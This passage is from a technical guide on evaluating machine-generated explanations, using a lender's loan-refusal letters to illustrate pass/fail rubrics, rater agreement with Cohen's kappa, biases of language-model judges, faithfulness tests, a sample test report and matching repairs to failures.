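Outcome tests are also of little use to someone making an appeal, who needs the facts of their own case. If an audit of decisions and data from many cases had shown that Dun & Bradstreet Austria's scores were right 95% of the time, CK would still not have known whether she was among the other 5%, or which fact about her to dispute. Huang and Grote object that replacing explanations with expert oversight gives individuals no part in challenging decisions about them.

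An auditor with full access to the system should still read the letters sent to applicants and test the reason each one gives. Suppose a letter says an applicant was refused a loan because of her debts. If the system still refuses her when her debts are removed, but approves her when the loan's purpose is changed from a holiday to home repairs, the auditor has found both a fault in the system and a false statement to a customer.

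## Scoring many explanations, reaching a verdict and repairing failures

A tester who has quizzed readers, compared files and rerun decisions has several kinds of results for each letter. To compare hundreds of letters, the tester needs written rules for turning those results into passes and failures. This rubric is for letters to refused applicants:

| Criterion | Pass | Fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
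| Clear | With only the letter, a reader correctly states the decision, the facts behind it and the next step | The reader gets any of these wrong | Quiz answers |
| Specific | The letter gives enough facts from this file to account for the refusal and to distinguish it from similar files that the lender approved | The same reasons fit an approved file, or stay the same when a decisive input changes | Comparisons between files |
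| Agrees with behaviour | Changing the cited factors, alone or together, has the effect the letter implies, and the letter omits no input that would have reversed the decision | A cited factor has no effect in any combination tested, or a decisive input is missing | Reruns of the system |
| Actionable | The applicant can make the recommended change and it brings approval, or the letter admits that no change would; the contact for a review replies | The advice doesn't work, the applicant can't follow it, or nobody replies | Reruns and trial appeals |

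The rubric doesn't use a 1-to-5 scale because two raters may disagree about what a 3 for actionability means, but both can see whether the system approved the file with debt payments of €696. If the tester couldn't run a check, the correct entry is "not tested", which doesn't count as a pass.

### Two published scorecards

The scorecard in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* measures how much an explanation helps people work out for themselves how a system behaves. Level 1 covers the inputs the system looked at, and levels 2 and 3 cover examples of its successes and failures. Level 4 covers its decision rules, and level 5 covers the reasons for its mistakes. At level 6, people can explore what would change a result, for example through counterfactuals, and at level 7 they can also give feedback that improves the system. An explanation gets the highest level any part of it reaches.

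This is useful to a developer deciding what to add to a screen, but it doesn't measure truth. Adding the false counterfactual "We would have approved a loan for home repairs" to the fluent letter would put it on level 6 with the good letter. The levels are also only a ranking, so averaging them makes no sense.

Four researchers at the FDA, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a framework for medical devices that does include truth. It has four steps:

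1. Consistency: do similar inputs get similar explanations?
2. Plausibility: does the explanation match what an expert would point to?
3. Fidelity: does it match how the model works?
4. Usefulness: does it help doctors with their task?

The researchers tried the first three steps on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. They compared two methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a model. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the model to see what each contributes, while Eigen CAM summarises the model's overall activity. Ablation CAM did better on both plausibility and fidelity.

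The order saves money, since only methods that pass the first three steps go on to studies with doctors. But testing plausibility before fidelity could remove the explanations that a lender most needs to see. Lago and colleagues themselves describe a classifier that relies on patient information in the background of an image. An explanation that highlights the background would be implausible but accurate, and would expose the flaw in the model. If our lender's system refused people for wanting a holiday, a letter giving that reason would look just as odd. The rubric therefore leaves plausibility out, and a strange but true reason is a signal to inspect the system. The FDA researchers leave the pass marks to each application.

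### Checking the raters

People have to judge some of the comparisons between files, so two raters should independently score at least a sample of the letters. Suppose they score 100 letters for specificity:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 60 | 12 |
| Rater A fails | 8 | 20 |

They agree on 80 letters, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Rater A passes 72% of the letters and rater B 68%. If they handed out passes at random at those rates, both would pass 0.72 × 0.68 = 49% of the letters and both would fail 0.28 × 0.32 = 9%, so they would agree on about 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters used:

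kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.579) ÷ (1 − 0.579) ≈ 0.52

So the raters achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. The gap between percentage agreement and kappa grows when nearly all letters pass, because two raters who pass almost everything will usually agree even if they can't recognise a bad letter. If both raters passed 78 letters, both failed two and they split the other 20 in the same way, agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be only 0.06.

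A kappa of 0.52 is too low to reach a verdict on these letters. The failure rate is 20% if a letter fails only when both raters fail it, but 40% if it fails when either rater does. The tester should read the 20 disputed letters, find the wording in the rubric that the raters understood differently, rewrite it and have the raters score new letters.

In *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, two raters first agreed on only about half of 34 systems. After they discussed their differences, brought in a third rater and refined the definitions, pairs of raters agreed on 70% to 87%. A final discussion brought agreement to 100%, but this doesn't show that a newcomer would give the same scores, because the raters had adjusted the definitions to fit these systems. A tester should report the agreement from before any discussion, on letters not used to write the rubric.

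Two raters can also agree and be wrong. If both believe that lenders dislike holiday loans, they may pass the fluent letter. Testers should therefore use reruns, not raters' opinions, to decide whether an explanation matches the system's behaviour.

### What XAI-Arena measured

Human raters are slow, so many testers use a model judge, a language model that scores explanations against written criteria. In XAI-Arena, a September 2026 study, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions. It rated them in four roles: developer, data scientist, manager and end user. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME, DiCE (which produces counterfactuals), partial dependence plots (which show how a model's predictions change with one input) and permutation importance (which measures how much accuracy falls when one input is shuffled).

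| Dimension | What the judge rated | Average rating | Highest-rated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived simplicity | How intuitive it is | 5.03 | Permutation importance |
| Clarity | How clear the presentation is | 5.70 | DiCE |
| Task adequacy | Whether it gives enough information to judge the prediction | 4.09 | SHAP |
| Trust calibration | Whether it helps people trust the model the right amount | 3.77 | Permutation importance |
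| Actionability | Whether it helps people take the right next step | 2.89 | DiCE |
| Transparency | How clearly it reveals the model's workings | 3.03 | SHAP |
| Faithfulness | How closely it reflects the model's real reasoning | 4.23 | SHAP |
| Interpretability | How understandable it is overall | 4.82 | Permutation importance |

No method came first on everything, which is a good reason not to use a single overall score. The role GPT-5.4 played affected its simplicity ratings most. It rated the explanations 1.84 points lower for simplicity as an end user than as a developer, but its faithfulness ratings changed little.

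To compare these ratings with people's, the researchers showed 48 participants six explanations of a single prediction about whether a telecoms customer would leave. Four of the explanations were text only. Pairing the average human and GPT-5.4 ratings for each of these four on eight dimensions gave 32 pairs, with a correlation of 0.693.

That figure can overstate how well the judge agrees with people. If both give high marks for clarity and low marks for actionability, their ratings will correlate even if they disagree about which explanation is clearer. Each dimension had only four explanations to compare, and the correlations within dimensions ranged from 1.000 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability. With four items, two unrelated rankings match perfectly one time in 24, so neither extreme is reliable. But a lender choosing between draft letters needs to know which one is more actionable,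 and the study provides no support for using the judge to decide that. The researchers also averaged GPT-5.4's ratings over the four roles, so the comparison doesn't show that a model can stand in for real end users.

Claude Opus 4.7 repeated all 9,988 text-only ratings, and its scores correlated with GPT-5.4's at between 0.39 and 0.80, depending on the dimension. The choice of judge therefore also affects the result.

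### Judged faithfulness and measured faithfulness

For SHAP and LIME, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the judge's faithfulness ratings with two kinds of technical measure. One removes inputs from the file, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records how much the model's output changes. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change a lot. The correlation between this measure and the ratings was −0.127, so the ratings were almost useless for predicting which explanations would pass this test.

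The other kind measures stability, or whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Its correlations with judged faithfulness were between 0.66 and 0.75, but a stable explanation can still be false. A lender that blamed every refusal on debts would score very well even if debts weren't the real reason. The researchers add that the correlation may partly reflect a general difference between SHAP and LIME, since SHAP was more stable and was also rated more faithful.

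They expected the two results to differ because each technical measure captures only one property, which is reasonable. But of these measures, only the removal test checks whether the factors mattered to the model, so the study provides no evidence that the judge could detect whether they did.

Two lenders could send the same letter about high debts to applicants with identical files, even though one system refused because of the debts and the other because of the holiday. Only the first letter would be true, but a judge that sees only the file and the letter would receive the same text in both cases, so it would have no basis for giving different scores. A better judge wouldn't solve this, because the information it needs isn't in the text.

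The judge can still use other clues. The XAI-Arena prompt included the type of model and the name of the explanation method. GPT-5.4 gave its highest faithfulness ratings to explanations of logistic regression, which has a reputation for being easy to read, and rated SHAP 2.23 points above LIME. These ratings may reflect the reputations of the models and methods. Adding a plot to the text also raised the average rating on all eight dimensions, including faithfulness.

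Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, found that fluent, relevant explanations can still be wrong. They trained three programs with different goals to play the video game Crafter and had language models explain the programs' choices. An evaluator model turned each explanation into five predictions, such as what the program would do if it had no iron. The researchers then changed the game to match and ran the program. When a language model wrote the explanations without any tools, only 14% of the predictions came true, yet the explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance to the question. Proposing tests is also a better job for a model judge than rating explanations directly, because the predictions can be checked by running the system being explained.

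Judges have trouble even when everything they need is in the text. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether judges could find faults in written reasoning after researchers replaced or deleted steps. They found it much harder to locate a faulty step than to detect that there was one, and they consistently overestimated how complete the shortened reasoning was.

### Length, fluency and the judge's own writing

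A fluent explanation can make a judge more lenient. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were correct. Adding an ordinary justification to the same answers reduced the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected from 42.4% to 29.7% on average. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect.

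The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers calculated

skill = z(w) − z(r)

strictness = ½ × (z(w) + z(r))

where w is the share of wrong answers rejected, r is the share of right answers rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Average strictness fell by about 0.4, while average skill didn't clearly change. The explanations had made the judges easier to please without helping them tell right from wrong.

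Two explanation types in this experiment resemble the control letters for a loan test, and they had the opposite effect. Empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from another question made all 14 much stricter. A judge could therefore correctly reject the lender's empty and borrowed letters and still pass a false reason that fits the file, so the planted false reason is the most important control here. The questions were hard enough that the judges could answer only about half without help, so the effect may be smaller for simple letters. Warning the judges, or having them solve the question first, gave limited or inconsistent protection.

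Studies differ on how answer length affects AI judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers among 21 judges on one benchmark, but warned against generalising from it. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text were more easily swayed by length than by the order of the answers. A lender can't predict from these studies how its judge will behave on its own letters, so it has to test the judge on them.

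Judges may also favour their own writing. This is harder to measure, because a model's letters might really be better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) deals with this by calculating how much more often a judge prefers a related model's responses than people do, then subtracting the same figure for six control judges. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and related model, which indicates bias.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes a bias that is particularly awkward for loan letters, a preference for concrete details such as numbers. An invented figure could earn a letter extra credit. Its method is to edit one irrelevant feature and keep the quality the same, and a lender can do this with its own letters:

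| Bias | Control letters | What a sound judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The good letter, and a copy with four polite but empty sentences | Gives both the same score |
| Length | The good letter, and a copy without the missed payments | Prefers the complete one |
| Fluency | A clumsy letter with the true reasons, and a polished one with a figure that contradicts the file | Passes only the first on accuracy |
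| Concrete details | "Your debts were too high", and the same sentence with a made-up percentage | Gives no credit for the made-up figure |
| Own writing | The same facts written up by the judge's model and by another model | Shows no more preference than human readers do |

A judge that passes these controls can screen letters for clarity and specificity, while people check a sample of both the letters it passes and those it fails. It shouldn't be used to decide whether a letter matches the system's behaviour.

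### From scores to a verdict

Averaging scores across criteria can hide serious failures. *AI Explainability Scorecard* (Novack, 2025) gives large language models 5 out of 5 for comprehensibility and accessibility, 2 for faithfulness and for usefulness to engineers, and 1 for consistency. The average is 3, a middling score for explanations that are easy to read but often untrue. These scores are one practitioner's assessment, with no published scoring method, but any average has the same problem.

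A letter should therefore pass only if it meets every criterion, and a system should pass only if its failure rate on each criterion stays within a set limit. More harmful failures should have lower limits. An applicant who doesn't understand a letter can phone the lender, but one who follows false advice may spend months paying off the wrong debt. A lender might accept 20% of letters being unclear but only 5% giving false reasons. Some failures, such as a letter that conceals a refusal caused by the applicant's nationality, should stop the release after a single confirmed case.

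Each failure rate also needs its 95% interval. The system passes a criterion if the whole interval is below the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the limit falls inside the interval, the result is undecided and the tester needs more letters. The tester should apply this rule separately to each group of applicants that the lender has reason to worry about.

### A sample report

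Suppose the lender keeps its scoring rule and has a language model write the refusal letters. All the results in this report are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Scoring rule in force since 1 June 2026; version 3 of the letter writer |
| Reader | Refused applicants |
| Sample | 300 refusals from September 2026, drawn at random in three groups of 100: borderline (scores 31 to 35), other refusals, and applicants with income from abroad, who appear only in the third group |
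| Method | One reader per letter took the quiz; two raters scored specificity (kappa 0.71 before discussion); the tester reran every file |
| Controls | All 30 faulty letters failed and all ten known good letters passed |

The next table gives the number of failures in each group of 100, the 95% interval and the result.

| Criterion and limit | Borderline | Other refusals | Income from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
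| Clear (20%) | 9 (5% to 16%): pass | 7 (3% to 14%): pass | 11 (6% to 19%): pass |
| Specific (10%) | 3 (1% to 8%): pass | 2 (1% to 7%): pass | 3 (1% to 8%): pass |
| Agrees with behaviour (5%) | 0 (0% to 4%): pass | 0 (0% to 4%): pass | 14 (9% to 22%): fail |
| Actionable (10%) | 6 (3% to 12%): undecided | 2 (1% to 7%): pass | 22 (15% to 31%): fail |

Fourteen letters gave foreign income as a reason, although changing the source of the income, alone or with other changes, never altered a decision. Twenty-two letters gave a debt target that didn't work, because the language model had calculated it from income in a foreign currency. Six borderline letters rounded the target up, for example from 29% of income to 30%, which would leave our applicant one point short.

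*Verdict.* The lender may keep using the letters for other refusals. Staff must write the letters to applicants with income from abroad until a repaired version passes. Borderline letters need a corrected target and a new test.

The system passed 93% of the 1,200 individual checks, so an average would have made it look ready for use. Testing another 200 letters might settle the undecided result for the borderline group, since 18 failures in 300 would give an interval of 4% to 9%. But the lender already knows the cause, so correcting the rounding first would take less work.

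Weights can help the lender decide what to repair first. If an unclear letter counts as 1 and a false reason as 10, the 27 unclear letters add up to 27 and the 14 letters with false reasons to 140. The lender shouldn't use these totals for the verdict, because they would again let good results on one criterion make up for bad results on another.

### Matching the repair to the failure

| Failure | Repair |
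|---|---|
| Letters use several names for the same factor | A fixed list of factor names |
| A stated reason had no effect | Reasons taken from the log of the decision |
| Nobody has checked the claims in a letter | A verification step that reruns the system |
| The advice doesn't work | Counterfactuals that a program has tested |
| The tester can't find a stable reason for the decisions | A simpler model |

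Fixed names make explanations easier to compare and audit. In Pawar and colleagues' experiments, choosing from a list made models' reasons more consistent, but the models still left out factors that mattered. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a fixed output format and a verification step whenever a language model puts calculated explanations into words, but they didn't test this.

Drawing reasons from a log works only if the log contains what decided the case. Kim and colleagues gave a language model the results of several explanation tools, including SHAP, and a structured procedure for using them. Only 17% of the resulting predictions were correct, barely more than the 14% without tools. Our lender is better placed because its log lists the exact points deducted for each factor. Software should copy these into the letter, since a language model can get a figure wrong even when it is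 given the correct one. This would remove foreign income from the 14 false letters, because the log shows no deduction for it.

The verification step has the best experimental support. Kim and colleagues' method, FAX, divides a draft explanation into separate claims and plans up to three tests for each claim that needs checking. To test the claim that a program made a pickaxe to gather iron, FAX can remove the iron and see whether the program still makes the pickaxe. It then deletes or rewrites claims that the tests refute, and omits uncertain claims or marks them as such. The share of predictions that came true rose from 17% to 46%. When Kim and colleagues replaced the tests with an instruction to reflect on the draft, the share was 18%, so the improvement came from querying the program. The explanations remained about as informative and fluent as before.

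More than half of the predictions were still wrong, and the benchmark had only 41 scenarios. On three sets of tabular data, which resemble loan files more closely, FAX performed about as well as earlier methods. Kim and colleagues argue that such data are a poor test, because a language model can often guess the decision from general knowledge. Even if they are right, the size of the benefit for lenders is still unknown. The lender should measure it by testing letters with and without the verification step.

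A tested counterfactual is reliable because the program accepts a change only if it changes the system's decision. For the 22 letters with useless targets, the program would convert the income to euros before searching for the highest debt payments at which the system would approve the applicant. It would also need a list of changes that applicants can make.

If a language model makes the decisions, its developer could also try to train it to explain them better. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes changing one factor and rewarding the model for mentioning it if the change altered the decision, or for leaving it out if the decision stayed the same, so that the model can't always earn the reward by mentioning everything. Most lenders can't retrain a commercial model, and those that can would have to test it on kinds of changes that weren't used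 in training.

The last repair is to replace the model that makes the decisions. With a points rule, anyone can recompute a score and check every reason in the letter, which rewriting the explanations cannot make possible for an opaque model. The new decisions may be less accurate, and the lender can measure the difference by running both models on past loans with known outcomes. If the difference is small, the simpler model is the better choice. If it is large, the lender can keep the complex model to advise a loan officer, who makes the decision and gives reasons they can defend. High ratings from a model judge are not a good reason to switch, because GPT-5.4 may have favoured logistic regression.

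### When to retest

The tester should check a repair on new letters as well as the ones that failed, to see whether it works beyond the known cases. The tester should also score all four criteria again, because a repair can cause new problems. For instance, a verification step might delete so many uncertain claims that the letter no longer explains the refusal.

After that, the lender should retest whenever it changes something that could affect a decision or its explanation:

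- the model, its settings or the company that hosts it
- the scoring rule, the pass mark or the credit policy
- the way software prepares the data, such as a new currency conversion
- the instructions for writing letters, or the explanation method
- the group of applicants, or the law that applies to them.

Explanations can change even when a model's accuracy is stable, so the retest is still needed. In Lago and colleagues' mammogram experiment, the highlighted areas changed noticeably with the X-ray dose and the angle of the image, although the model's accuracy stayed stable.

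Providers sometimes update models with little notice, so the lender should also run a small fixed set of files every week and compare the decisions and stated reasons with the previous results. A full test once a year is a sensible minimum for a system that hasn't changed, though appeals can make an earlier one necessary. If staff overturn several refusals because of the same wrong figure, or the lender again refuses applicants who followed its advice, the tester should examine those letters immediately and add the files to the next sample.
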